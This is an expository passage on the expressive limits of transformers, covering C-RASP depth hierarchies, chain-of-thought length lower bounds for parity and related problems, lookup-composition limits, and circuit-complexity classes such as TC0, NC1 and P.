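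Even when a C-RASP program exists for a task, this restriction can make it very large. Altabaa and colleagues studied a family of lookup tasks, in which the model must find an item that matches a query. One softmax head can solve the task with a width proportional to m, the parameter that sets the task's size. Any C-RASP program for it must have a size at least on the order of 2<sup>m</sup>/m. For m = 20, ignoring constant factors, that is a program size of at least about 52,000, compared with a head width of 20. C-RASP is therefore a good guide to what transformers can do by counting, but it underestimates them on lookup tasks.

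### What each extra layer adds

C-RASP also describes exactly what extra layers add, at least for one type of transformer. The depth of a program is the number of counts nested inside one another, so the bracket program has depth 2. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that programs of depth k can solve exactly the same problems as transformers with k layers. These transformers have a causal mask and a start marker but no position vectors. They round to a fixed number of bits everywhere except in the long sums inside attention.

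Every added layer makes new problems solvable. The proof uses the problem of recognising strings made of a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. For example, aabb has two blocks and abab has four. A one-layer model cannot accept aabb and reject abab, because both have two a's and two b's and end in b, but a two-layer model can. In general, recognising k + 1 blocks is possible with k + 1 layers but not with k.

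The proof removes one layer at a time. Each innermost comparison in a program, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", can be drawn as a straight line on a graph of the number of a's against the number of b's. A string is a path across this graph. Yang and colleagues fix the beginning and end of the string so that the middle of the path stays in a rectangle that none of the lines crosses. There, each innermost comparison always gives the same result, so the program no longer needs it and the program's depth drops by one. Repeating this leaves a program of depth 1 that cannot detect the order of letters in the middle of the string. But changing that order can change the number of blocks, so the program must give the wrong answer for at least one string.

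In experiments, small transformers without position vectors followed the theory closely. The models had to predict which symbols could come next in a string with a known number of blocks. This is slightly easier than recognising the string, and k layers should be enough for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. Models with one, two, three and four layers were perfect on k + 2 blocks, but with one more block their accuracy fell to 22, 51, 37 and 49 per cent respectively. Deeper models did not always reach the theoretical limit, and a model with ten layers was only 62 per cent accurate on twelve blocks.

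Deeper nesting in the input doesn't always require more layers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives a program of depth 2 for brackets nested up to four deep. A program can check a depth limit by comparing it with the number of unmatched opening brackets at every position, so raising the limit doesn't require more nested counts. By contrast, the selection method for hard attention needs another round of matching for each level.

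Counting can save layers even at fixed precision, where a model can count only up to some limit. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) studies a restricted version of C-RASP that matches transformers with fixed precision throughout. This version can express the same problems as the logic Li and Cotterell used for such models, which can only test whether an earlier position has some property. To describe a string of exactly 1,000 a's, that logic needs 1,000 nested statements, which translate into 1,000 layers. A program that counts can test for at least 1,000 a's with a single count.

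## Parity and the length a chain of thought must have

A transformer with hard attention cannot compute parity in one pass, so it needs a chain of thought. The obvious chain consists of the parities of longer and longer prefixes. For 10110 it is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last token is the answer. Each token depends only on the token before it and the next input bit, so every pass is easy, but a thousand bits take a thousand tokens. Amiri and colleagues proved that no chain for parity can be shorter by more than a constant factor. (The conference version of their paper gives the first author's surname as Bavandpour, and other papers cite it under that name.)

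Every input bit can affect the output of AND, as with parity, but a transformer can compute AND without a chain of thought. A proof that parity needs one must therefore use some property that AND lacks.

### How many bits settle the answer

A single 0 is enough to determine AND, but even N − 1 bits are not enough to determine parity, because the last bit can still make the number of 1s odd or even. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (Dahiya and Mahajan, 2022) uses the standard term *certificate* for a set of bits that determines the answer. In 1101, the third bit alone is a certificate for AND. In 1111, the only certificate for AND is all four bits, so AND and parity both require all N bits in the worst case. In the best case, the smallest certificate has one bit for AND and N bits for parity.

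A *restriction* fixes some input bits and leaves the others free. If we write a star for each free bit, \*\*0\* fixes the third of four bits to 0. AND is constant under this restriction, because it is always 0. Parity is constant only if the restriction fixes every bit. Under 110\*, for example, the parity equals the last bit.

The two functions also differ in average sensitivity, the measure that ruled out parity for one-layer models. For N = 3, the table gives the *sensitivity* at each input, which is the count before averaging:

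| Inputs | Sensitivity of AND | Sensitivity of parity |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 1 | 3 |
| 111 | 3 | 3 |
| Average over the eight inputs | 0.75 | 3 |

For general N, AND has a sensitivity of N at the all-1s string, 1 at each of the N strings with a single 0, and 0 everywhere else. The averages are therefore

$$\frac{N+N}{2^N}=\frac{N}{2^{N-1}}\ \text{ for AND},\qquad N\ \text{ for parity}.$$

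With 20 bits, the average sensitivity is about 0.00004 for AND and 20 for parity. Functions in AC0 have an average sensitivity of at most some power of log N, so parity's average of N also shows that it lies outside AC0. Amiri and colleagues chose problems with an average sensitivity proportional to N because such problems are also hard for transformers to learn, but their proof about chain length relies on restrictions.

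### A tempting proof that fails

Counting the bits that a hard-attention transformer can read per token is not enough to prove that parity needs a long chain of thought. Parity depends on every bit, each head reads only one position, and a model has a fixed number of heads, so it can take in only a fixed number of bits per token. But AND also depends on every bit, and a hard-attention transformer can compute it without a long chain.

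The whole input determines which position a head reads, so it is a mistake to count only the bits that the head copies. A correct proof has to show that, for parity, the model cannot gain enough from this dependence. Amiri and colleagues show this by fixing a small share of the input bits so that the positions the heads read hardly depend on the rest.

The head for AND shows how this can happen. Suppose it takes a string of 1,000 bits and breaks ties to the left, and we fix the fourth bit to 0. Every position then attends to the leftmost 0, which is at position 4 or earlier, so the choice depends only on the first three bits. Each position's vector after the layer also depends on its own bit, which makes at most four bits in total.

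### Making every position depend on a few bits

A similar restriction exists for every hard-attention transformer. For any chosen share below 100 per cent, such as 99 per cent, it can leave at least that share of a long input free. Every vector in the model, at every position and layer, then depends on at most c free bits, where c does not grow with N. Hahn's 2019 theorem guaranteed this bound only for the final output. Amiri and colleagues needed a single restriction that works for all the vectors at once, because later tokens can attend to any of them.

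The proof removes one layer at a time. Suppose every vector entering a layer depends on at most c bits. A position's own vector then has at most 2<sup>c</sup> possible values, and each value can lead a head to rank the other positions differently. For each ranking, the restriction fixes enough bits that only k positions can still come first, where k is a constant. Each of these positions depends on c bits. With H heads, the vector leaving the layer therefore depends on at most

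$$c+H\cdot 2^c\cdot k\cdot c=c\,(2^c kH+1)$$

bits. To show that a suitable restriction exists, the proof chooses one at random and shows that it works with a probability above zero. Complexity theorists use the same technique to prove that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

### Fixing the chain token by token

Now suppose that a hard-attention transformer with L layers and H heads per layer computes some function with a chain of M tokens, counting the answer as the last. We start from the restriction above and fix more bits until the whole chain is constant:

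1. The model computes the first token at the last input position. The vectors there depend on at most c bits in each layer, so we can make the first token constant by fixing at most cL bits.
2. The model computes the second token at the position of the first, which now always holds the same symbol. For a head in the first layer, we work out the highest score that each earlier position could still get, over all settings of the free bits. We pick the position for which this is highest, and fix the bits it depends on, at most c of them, so that it does get that score. No other position can beat it, so the head reads this position whatever the remaining bits are.
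3. We do the same for the other heads and then for the later layers. This takes at most cHL bits and makes the second token constant.
4. We repeat this for every later token.

In total we fix at most cHLM more bits. The answer is the last token, so it is then constant. This proves the general theorem that if a hard-attention transformer computes a function with a chain that grows more slowly than N, then for any fraction C below 1 and all long enough inputs, some restriction makes the function constant while leaving at least CN bits free.

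For parity, no restriction with even one free bit does this. The bits we fix along the way must therefore use up all of the CN bits that were free at the start, so

$$cHLM\ge CN,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad M\ge\frac{C}{cHL}\,N.$$

The chain must grow in proportion to N, even if the position vectors and the feed-forward parts are arbitrary, the chain's vocabulary grows with N, and each input length has its own transformer.

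However, the constant in front of N is extremely small. With one head per layer and k = 10, c grows from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. The input would then need about a billion bits before the inequality guaranteed even one token. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the chain has to grow, but it gives no useful number for a string of 500 bits.

### What the theorem says about AND

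Setting one bit of AND's input to 0 makes the function constant and leaves the other N − 1 bits free. AND meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem correctly gives no lower bound for it.

But a function that meets the condition may still need a long chain. Consider a function that outputs 0 if the first bit is 0, and otherwise outputs the parity of the remaining bits. Setting the first bit to 0 makes the function constant, but setting it to 1 leaves the parity of N − 1 bits, which needs a chain of length proportional to N. So to get the best bound from the theorem, we sometimes have to fix part of the input first and apply the theorem to the function that remains.

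### Exact chain lengths for one layer

For models with one layer, the exact chain length is known. It depends on decision trees, which compute a function by reading one bit at a time. AND and parity both require trees of depth N, since every bit may have to be read, but their trees have different shapes. A number called the *rank* measures this difference. An endpoint of the tree has rank 0. A node that reads a bit has a rank one higher than its two branches if their ranks are equal, and otherwise has the larger of their ranks.

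In the tree for AND, the answer 0 always leads to an endpoint, so the rank is 1 at the last question and stays 1 at every question above it. In the tree for parity, the two branches below each question have equal rank, so the rank rises by one at every level and reaches N. Dahiya and Mahajan use these two functions to illustrate a difference that rank captures but depth misses.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, proved that a function's rank is exactly the number of tokens, including the answer, that a one-layer, one-head transformer with hard attention needs to compute it. AND takes one token, the answer itself, and parity takes N. The head ranks every possible pair of a position and a symbol by score, and returns the highest-ranked pair that occurs in the input. This is like going through a list of yes-or-no questions until the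 first yes. For AND, the questions are "is bit 1 a 0?", "is bit 2 a 0?" and so on. The head gets through all the noes in one pass, so only the yeses add to the token count.

H heads can shorten the chain by at most a factor of H, so a one-layer model with eight heads needs at least 125 tokens to compute the parity of 1,000 bits. Unlike the bound for several layers, this one has no huge hidden constant. Some problems fall between AND and parity in the length of chain they need. For example, finding the position of the k-th 1 in a long enough string takes exactly k tokens, however many heads the layer has, because each token can only move on to the next 1.

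### Problems for machines with finite memory

Amiri and colleagues considered the yes-or-no problems that a machine with finite memory can solve by reading the string once. They proved that hard attention solves such a problem without a chain if it is in AC0, as AND is, and that otherwise, as with parity, every chain must grow in proportion to N. None of these problems therefore needs a chain of about √N or log N tokens.

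The proof uses a 1992 algebraic result by Barrington and colleagues, which implies that every finite-memory problem outside AC0 contains a form of modular counting. For each such problem, there are two blocks of symbols, u and v, of equal length, and a fixed prefix and suffix. When the string between the prefix and suffix consists only of these blocks, the answer depends on the number of u's modulo some number greater than 1. For parity, u is 1, v is 0 and the modulus is 2. Fixing only some of the blocks never determines the count, so the length of the chain must grow linearly with the input length.

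A linear chain is also always enough, because the model can write down the machine's state after each symbol. With suitable position vectors, the model needs no chain to check whether a string's length is even. It does need a linear chain to check whether the number of a's is divisible by three, or whether N shuffles of five objects cancel out.

### Multiplication, medians and paths in a graph

Amiri and colleagues proved similar bounds for three problems that need more than finite memory, and constructed chains that match or nearly match them:

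| Problem | The chain must grow at least like | Chain constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Is there a path between two points in a graph with E edges and V points? | E log V | E log V |

For multiplication, the bound holds even for computing only the middle digit of the product. In long multiplication, the middle column has the most entries, about N products of one digit from each number. The middle digit depends on whether the sum of this column and the carries into it is odd or even, so fixing a small share of the input digits cannot determine it. The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

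Long multiplication would take about N² tokens. The shorter chain uses a version of the fast Fourier transform to convert each number into a list of values modulo a prime, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and converts the result back. For N = 1,000, N log<sub>2</sub> N is about 10,000 and N² is a million, though the constant factors also matter. Small transformers trained on this chain were at least 99.8 per cent accurate on numbers of 8 to 16 binary digits.

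A model usually writes out a product digit by digit, and Amiri and colleagues think the earlier digits help too little to serve as a chain of thought for the later ones. They conjecture that no combination of input digits and earlier product digits gives much information about the next digit, and numerical tests support this. If the conjecture is true, a hard-attention transformer cannot write the product directly with only a constant number of extra tokens.

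The chain for the median lists the numbers in increasing order until it reaches the middle. For the list 7, 2, 9, 4, 5, the chain is 2, 4, 5. At each step, one head selects the smallest number that is larger than the last one written. The lower bound on the chain's length holds because fixing a small share of the digits in the list cannot determine the median.

The bound for paths comes from turning parity into a graph. The graph has two points, "even so far" and "odd so far", at the start and after each bit. Two edges lead from each pair of points to the next, joining even to even and odd to odd if the bit is 0, and even to odd and odd to even if it is 1. For the string 101, the path from the first "even" point goes to odd, stays at odd, and returns to even. A path leads from the first "even" point to the last one exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a short chain for finding paths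 would also give a short chain for parity. The chain that matches this bound uses breadth-first search, which keeps a list of edges to follow and works through it in order.

None of these bounds grows much faster than the length of the input. As Amiri and colleagues explain, a hard-attention transformer can simulate a Turing machine using about one token per step. Proving that a problem needs N² tokens would therefore also prove that a Turing machine needs about N² steps to solve it, and researchers have been unable to prove such bounds even for problems that seem extremely hard.

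### Shorter chains in experiments

The theorem allows a chain for parity to be shorter by a constant factor. A model could write only every k-th prefix parity and work out the parity of k new bits in each pass. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and two heads per layer to do this on strings of up to 500 bits, using a separate model for each combination of input length and chain length. The models succeeded only for k up to about 3, so they still needed about 167 tokens for 500 bits.

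A limit of 3 is much stricter than the theorem implies. Once the heads have collected ten bits, a feed-forward network can compute their parity exactly, so a model with enough heads could in principle use a chain one tenth as long. Larger models or longer training might allow shorter chains than these models managed. For medians, the models always succeeded with the full chain but sometimes failed when it left out every second number.

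He and colleagues ran a similar test on word problems, in which the model has to combine N shuffles into one. The four-layer transformers solved the task only when they wrote a token for every shuffle.

Amiri and colleagues also looked at two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. On parity with 10 to 70 bits, the chains that led to correct answers grew at least in proportion to the input length. DeepSeek-R1 copied out every bit, counted the 1s and checked whether the count was even. This supports the theorem only weakly, because a model may write far more than it needs to.

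### Does the bound hold for other kinds of attention?

The main objection to the theorem is that it covers only hard attention. The linear bound for parity is false for averaging and softmax attention, which can both compute parity in a single pass. Majority is an even simpler example. A single averaging head can compute it without a chain of thought, but the theorem implies that a hard-attention transformer needs a chain of linear length, because fixing a tenth of the bits cannot decide a majority.

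Amiri and colleagues reply that trained transformers fail at their four problems without a chain, whatever kind of attention a theorist assumes. They attribute this to the problems' high sensitivity, which makes the required weights hard to find by training. They leave open whether training could find a shorter-than-linear chain for any of these problems under another model of attention. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer softmax construction for parity does not answer this, because it shows only that suitable weights exist.

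A softmax attention model with only one layer also needs more heads, instead of more tokens, to compute parity on longer inputs, whereas AND needs only one head and a cut-off. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that one layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. A more complicated function after the layer can replace some of the heads. In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) proves that if this function is a ratio of two polynomials, the number of heads times the degree of the polynomials must grow in proportion to N.

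### A bound based on communication

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, prove lower bounds in a model called the bounded attention prefix oracle, which limits how much information can move through a transformer. We cut the input at any point into a prefix and a suffix. The suffix side must produce the next token using the suffix, an *a*-bit summary of the prefix computed without access to the suffix, and up to *b* tokens that it selects from the prefix. Computation on both sides is otherwise unlimited. For the lower bounds, *a* and *b* must stay constant as the input grows.

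Parity is easy in this model because the summary can be a single bit, the parity of the prefix. AND is just as easy. Majority is hard because the summary would have to record roughly how far the 1s are ahead in the prefix, and a constant number of bits cannot hold a number that grows with N. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that majority needs a chain at least proportional to N. They proved the same lower bound for deciding whether two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of m, and a lower bound proportional to the number of edges for finding paths in graphs.

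The proofs use two prefixes that have the same summary but need different answers for some suffix. Both prefixes contain the same decoy tokens, which the suffix side always selects, so it receives identical information in both cases and must be wrong in one. To cover a chain of thought, the construction has to keep the information identical at every step. Each extra token in the chain requires more decoys, and the input has room for enough of them as long as the chain is short compared with N.

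The oracle and hard attention thus give different results for parity, because the oracle leaves out the difficulty of computing the one-bit summary, which hard attention cannot compute in a single pass. The oracle's limit on majority is also too strict for a model with log precision, because an averaging head can pass on a count of log N bits.

| Problem | Chain with hard attention | Chain in the prefix oracle | Chain with averaging attention and log precision |
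|---|---|---|---|
| AND | None | None | None |
| Parity | About N | None | None |
| Majority | About N | At least about N | None |
| Paths in a graph | About E log V | At least about E | Longer than log N, if TC0 is smaller than NC1 |

On majority, large language models in experiments behaved more like the oracle than like an ideal averaging head. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, since superseded, on their three hard problems at sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. On easy problems, such as finding a maximum, it was nearly perfect without reasoning, and when it did reason, it used no more tokens on larger inputs.

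Much of that reasoning was unnecessary, however. With its internal reasoning off, GPT-5.2 could solve the two other hard problems at size 101 when the prompt asked for a written chain of 200 words. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too low. The required length may well grow in proportion to the input, but models often write several times as much as they need.

For averaging and softmax attention with log precision, the general lower bound is much weaker. Li and colleagues proved that a chain of about log N tokens does not take a transformer beyond TC0. A circuit of constant depth can check every possible chain of length log N at once, because the number of such chains is polynomial in N. If each token is one of two symbols, for example, there are only about a million chains of 20 tokens. For each chain, the circuit tests whether every token is the one the model would have written. Any problem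 outside TC0 therefore needs a chain that grows faster than log N. Finding paths in a graph is such a problem if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

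## Problems whose steps depend on one another

In AND, majority and parity, all the bits can contribute to the answer at once. Other problems consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. For example, to find the country where Alan Turing was born, we first need to find the town, then look up its country. These problems range in difficulty from two lookups to computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. Researchers have proved that a transformer without enough layers or width cannot solve the easiest ones, but the limits on solving the harder ones in a single pass depend on conjectures about circuits.

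### Two lookups in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied function composition, which means computing f(g(x)) from a table of f and a table of g. In the Turing example, g gives the birthplaces of n people, f gives the countries of n towns, and the prompt ends with a question about one person, x. They proved that a single layer must get some of these questions wrong if

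$$H(d+1)\,p<n\log_2 n,$$

where H is the number of heads, d is the number of entries in each head's output and p is the number of bits in each entry.

In the proof, three imaginary people each hold part of the prompt. Faye has the table of countries, Grace has the table of birthplaces, and Xavier has the question. All three know that the question is about Turing. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

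If one layer could answer the question, the three could run it together. A head's output at Xavier's position is a ratio of two sums over all positions:

$$y=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Faye can add up the terms from her own tokens. For each of the H heads, she sends Xavier d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator. At p bits per number, this takes H(d + 1)p bits. Xavier adds the parts from Grace and from his own tokens, divides the numerator by the denominator, and finishes the layer's computation.

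But Faye doesn't know that Turing was born in London, so her message has to work for every town. There are n<sup>n</sup> possible tables for f. If her message has fewer than n log<sub>2</sub> n bits, two different tables must produce the same message. These two tables disagree about some town, and Turing may have been born there. If he was, Xavier receives the same information for both tables, so his answer is wrong for one of them.

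For example, take a layer with 32 heads, 128 entries per head and 16 bits per entry, a common size in models with about seven billion parameters. Faye's message has 66,048 bits. Describing an arbitrary f on 10,000 towns takes 132,877 bits, so the layer must fail, and by the theorem it gets at least 17 per cent of questions wrong if the tables are random. The theorem allows f to take 10,000 different values, far more than there are countries. With 200 countries, the table still takes about 76,000 bits, so the same argument works. With 5,000 towns and 5,000 possible values, the table takes only 61,439 bits, and the theorem no longer applies.

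Peng and colleagues note that Grace's table hardly matters in the proof, because she can tell Xavier the town without the message counting toward the communication limit. One layer would fail even at "where was Einstein born?" if it had to answer at the question mark. In the first layer, that position doesn't yet contain the information that the question is about Einstein, so its heads cannot search for his entry.

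Two layers are enough for the Turing question. At the word "Turing" in the question, the first layer can retrieve "London" and the second can retrieve London's country. Peng and colleagues proposed that the limit they proved may be a cause of false statements by language models, but their proof covers only a single layer, and those models have dozens.

They also proved that when a one-layer model with a chain of thought has to apply the same table many times in a row, the chain needs a number of tokens at least proportional to √(n/(Hdp)). The constant of proportionality is small, so for the layer described above, the bound is uninformative unless the table has more than about 650 million entries.

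### More lookups than layers

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the argument to any fixed number of layers. The problem it uses resembles a train journey with L legs. A table gives the station at the end of the first leg for every starting station. Each later leg has its own table, which gives the destination for every combination of station and line. The prompt lists the tables from the last leg to the first, then gives the starting station and the lines to take.

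For example, suppose a journey starts at station 7 and has three legs, with the second on the red line and the third on the blue line, as given in the question. In the first table, the entry for station 7 is 4. In the second table, the entry for station 4 and the red line is 9. In the third table, the entry for station 9 and the blue line is 2, so the answer is 2.

A model with L + 1 layers can make this journey at the last position. One layer reads the starting station, and each of the others looks up one leg. The model's width Hdp only has to grow like a power of log N, where N is the length of the prompt. But with one layer fewer, a model with a causal mask fails whenever

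$$Hdp\le N^{1/16^{L}}.$$

So with L layers, the width must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of N. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three.

The width of a fixed-size model with log precision grows only like log N, which is eventually smaller than any fixed power of N. Once the tables are large enough, the model therefore fails on journeys with as many legs as it has layers. So no model of this kind can make journeys of every length in a single pass, and this result doesn't depend on any conjecture. A one-layer model can handle them all if it writes one token for each leg.

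The theorem, like the bound on chains for parity, describes growth and gives no useful numbers. The layer from the Turing example has Hdp = 65,536, or 2<sup>16</sup>. For a model with two such layers, the theorem guarantees a failure only if the prompt has at least 2<sup>4096</sup> tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

The result depends on the causal mask. The tables come before the question, so the mask prevents the model from using the lines listed in the question when it processes the tables. It therefore can't determine which entries to join into longer stretches of the journey. Without a mask, every entry could first attend to the lines. Each further layer could then double the length of the stretches, from one leg to two, four and eight, so a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough.

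In the proof, each table belongs to a player and each layer is a round of messages. Players request information from those earlier in the prompt, and each reply is at most 2Hdp bits for each token that the requesting player holds. For each round in turn, Chen and colleagues find many versions of the earliest tables that lead to exactly the same replies, while many stations remain possible as the end of the journey so far. After the last round, at least two versions of the first table in the prompt have led to the same replies but differ in an entry that some question asks for. The model gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

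### Shuffles of five objects

Both proofs depend on tables too large to summarise in a short message. But a long sequence of steps may also be hard, even if each step is tiny. The standard example is finding the final order of five objects after a list of shuffles. Mathematicians call this the word problem for the group S<sub>5</sub>.

Suppose the list contains only two kinds of shuffle: "swap" exchanges the first two objects, and "cycle" moves the first object to the end. Starting from ABCDE, four shuffles have the following effect:

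| Shuffle | Start | Swap | Cycle | Cycle | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | ABCDE | BACDE | ACDEB | CDEBA | DCEBA |

The sequence of the shuffles matters. Swap and then cycle gives ACDEB, but cycle and then swap gives CBDEA.

Communication arguments give no bound for tracking shuffles of five objects, just as the prefix oracle gives none for parity. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so seven bits are enough to record the net effect of any number of shuffles. If the problem is hard for a transformer, the difficulty must be in computing those seven bits in a fixed number of layers.

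We can combine the shuffles in pairs instead of applying them one after another. The first two shuffles in the table together turn ABCDE into ACDEB, and the last two together would turn ABCDE into CBDEA. That second pair puts the third object first, leaves the second in place, and then takes the fourth, fifth and first. Doing this to ACDEB gives DCEBA, as before. Repeating the pairing forms a tree, like the tree of gates for AND, so 1,024 shuffles take only 10 rounds. Each combination needs a small circuit of fixed size, so the total depth is proportional to log N and the problem is in NC1. Nobody knows a way to do it in constant depth with a polynomial number of gates.

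### Sequences with a shortcut

Some sequences of dependent steps have a constant-depth shortcut. Addition modulo m is the simplest case. If a clock shows 12 and we move it forward by 7, 9, 11 and 8 hours, we can find the final time without working out the time after each move. We add the numbers to get 35 and take the remainder after dividing by 12, which is 11. The order of the moves doesn't matter, so we only need to know how often each number occurs.

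To find the remainder of a sum after division by m, a transformer can use its method for parity once for each number from 1 to m − 1, if the position vectors record remainders after division by m. In the sequence 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 with m = 3, there are two 1s and three 2s, so the counts have remainders 2 and 0. A feed-forward network combines these into 2·1 + 0·2 = 2, the remainder of the full sum, 8.

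A shortcut can exist even if the order matters. For example, suppose a robot on a circular track obeys two commands, "step" and "turn round". The direction of each step depends on whether the number of earlier turns is odd or even. A circuit can work out this parity for every step at once, and then count the steps in each direction. For the commands step, step, turn, step, turn, step, step, the directions are +, +, −, + and +, so the robot ends three places ahead of where it started.

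With three places on the track, the robot has six possible states, and its commands combine in the same way as shuffles of three objects. Shuffles of three or four objects break down into a few stages of counting with remainders, so both problems are in TC0. Shuffles of five objects don't break down in this way. Mathematicians first needed this fact to explain why equations of the fifth degree have no general formula for their solutions.

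### Why one solution would carry the whole class

The shuffle problem is *complete* for NC1, which means that it belongs to NC1 and that a constant-depth circuit can translate any other problem in NC1 into it. Barrington proved this in the 1980s by showing that shuffles can simulate logic gates.

We can compute the AND of two bits, a and b, by shuffling three objects so that they end in a new order only if both bits are 1. Let x be the shuffle that swaps the first two objects, and y the one that swaps the last two. We perform x, y, x, y, but leave out both x's if a = 0 and both y's if b = 0. If both bits are 0, nothing moves. If only one bit is 1, the same swap happens twice, which restores the original order. If both bits are 1, the order changes from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

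To compute the AND of two such results, we replace each swap with a sequence of swaps. With three objects, this fails at the next level because the results are rotations such as CAB. Two rotations have the same effect in either order, so performing both and then undoing both returns the objects to their original order. With five objects, we can choose the shuffles so that every AND produces the same kind of shuffle we started with, which lets the construction continue to any depth. An extra fixed shuffle can act as a NOT gate, and AND and NOT together give OR.

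Each level of gates makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes a sequence of about a million shuffles. If the depth is log<sub>2</sub> N, the length is about N<sup>2</sup>, which is polynomial in N.

A constant-depth solution for shuffles would therefore solve every problem in NC1, because a circuit could translate the input into shuffles and compute their net effect, all in constant depth. TC0 and NC1 would then be the same class. So if even one problem in NC1 is outside TC0, the shuffle problem is too.

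If a log-precision transformer could solve the shuffle problem in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be equal, because every such transformer has an equivalent TC0 circuit. But the same transformer might not be able to solve every other problem in NC1 on its own. Someone would first have to translate each input into a shuffle problem, which may be much longer than the original.

### Formulas, paths and circuits

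Evaluating a logical formula is another complete problem for NC1. The input is a formula with its truth values filled in, such as ((1 AND 0) OR 1) AND (NOT 0), and the output is its value, here 1. The brackets in a formula of length N can be nested nearly N levels deep, but rearranging the work reduces the depth to about log N.

The next harder classes of problems involve paths. Suppose every point in a network has exactly one arrow leading out of it, and we want to know where we end up after following N arrows. A machine only needs to store its current point and the number of steps taken so far. For a network of a million points, each of these two numbers takes about 20 bits. The class LOGSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with working memory proportional to log N, and following such a path is complete for it. Testing whether two points are connected is also complete for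 LOGSPACE if every link works in both directions.

If a point can have several arrows leading out of it, the machine may have to try many routes, and it doesn't have enough memory to record which points it has visited. The problem is then complete for NL, the class of problems that a LOGSPACE machine could solve if it always guessed the right next move.

We can see why by drawing each state of such a machine as a point, with an arrow from one state to another if the machine can move from the first to the second in one step. The machine's memory is a fixed multiple of log N bits, so it has only polynomially many states, even counting the positions of its heads. It accepts its input exactly when a path leads from the starting state to an accepting one. A general method for finding paths would therefore solve every problem in NL.

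Evaluating circuits is the hardest of these problems. Unlike a formula, a circuit can use the result of one gate in many places, so a small circuit may correspond to an enormous formula. The problem is complete for P, which we can again show by translation. We unroll a Turing machine that runs for T steps into T rows of gates, where each row computes the contents of the tape from the row above. If constant-depth circuits could evaluate all circuits, they could also do every polynomial-time computation in a fixed number of parallel steps, so most researchers believe that they can't.

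Logic puzzles occur at two levels of this ladder. Peng and colleagues point out that deciding whether a set of clues can all be true is NL-complete if each clue links at most two facts, as in "Ann or Bob is lying". The problem is P-complete if the clues have the form "if these facts are true, then so is this one", with any number of conditions.

"On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture" concludes that transformers cannot solve path-finding unless LOGSPACE equals NL, and cannot evaluate circuits unless LOGSPACE equals P, because a machine can simulate a single pass with logarithmic memory if it recomputes earlier layers' results whenever it needs them. Since a single pass also stays inside TC0, which is no larger than LOGSPACE, weaker assumptions are enough. We need only assume that TC0 is smaller than NL for path-finding, and smaller than P for circuit evaluation.

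A complete problem can have special cases that are much easier than the general problem. Peng and colleagues used their theorem to explain why language models fail at multiplying long numbers, because long multiplication is a kind of circuit. But TC0 circuits can multiply, so the theorem doesn't rule out multiplication in one pass. Similarly, a completeness result doesn't by itself show that a model can't handle a particular puzzle or program in one pass.

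### What exactly is unproved

The classes on the ladder are nested:

$$\mathrm{TC}^0\subseteq\mathrm{NC}^1\subseteq\mathrm{LOGSPACE}\subseteq\mathrm{NL}\subseteq\mathrm{P}.$$

Nobody has proved that any of these classes is larger than the one before it. Even TC0 and P might be equal, as Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026, and that question was still open in early December. If they are equal, constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve every problem in these classes.

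| Problem | Complete for | Is it beyond a single pass with log precision? |
|---|---|---|
| Two lookups, with one layer | | Proved, if the table is too large for the layer |
| L lookups, with L layers and a causal mask | | Proved, if the width grows too slowly |
| Net effect of N shuffles of five objects | NC1 | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Value of a formula | NC1 | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Following a path with one arrow per point | LOGSPACE | Yes, if TC0 ≠ LOGSPACE |
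| Is there a path between two points, with one-way arrows? | NL | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NL |
| Output of a circuit | P | Yes, if TC0 ≠ P |

Claims lower in the table are safer because they need weaker assumptions. The claim about shuffles needs the strongest one, that TC0 is smaller than NC1. If that is true, TC0 is also smaller than all the larger classes. The claim about circuits needs only that TC0 is smaller than P, which could be true even if TC0 equals NC1.

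The conjectures are also stronger than we need to show that transformers can't solve some problems in P in a single pass. Even if TC0 and P were equal, the circuits for some problems might be too large for any fixed transformer to simulate in a pass of about N<sup>2</sup> operations. The time hierarchy theorem rules out some problems in P without any conjecture, but only artificial ones about Turing machines.

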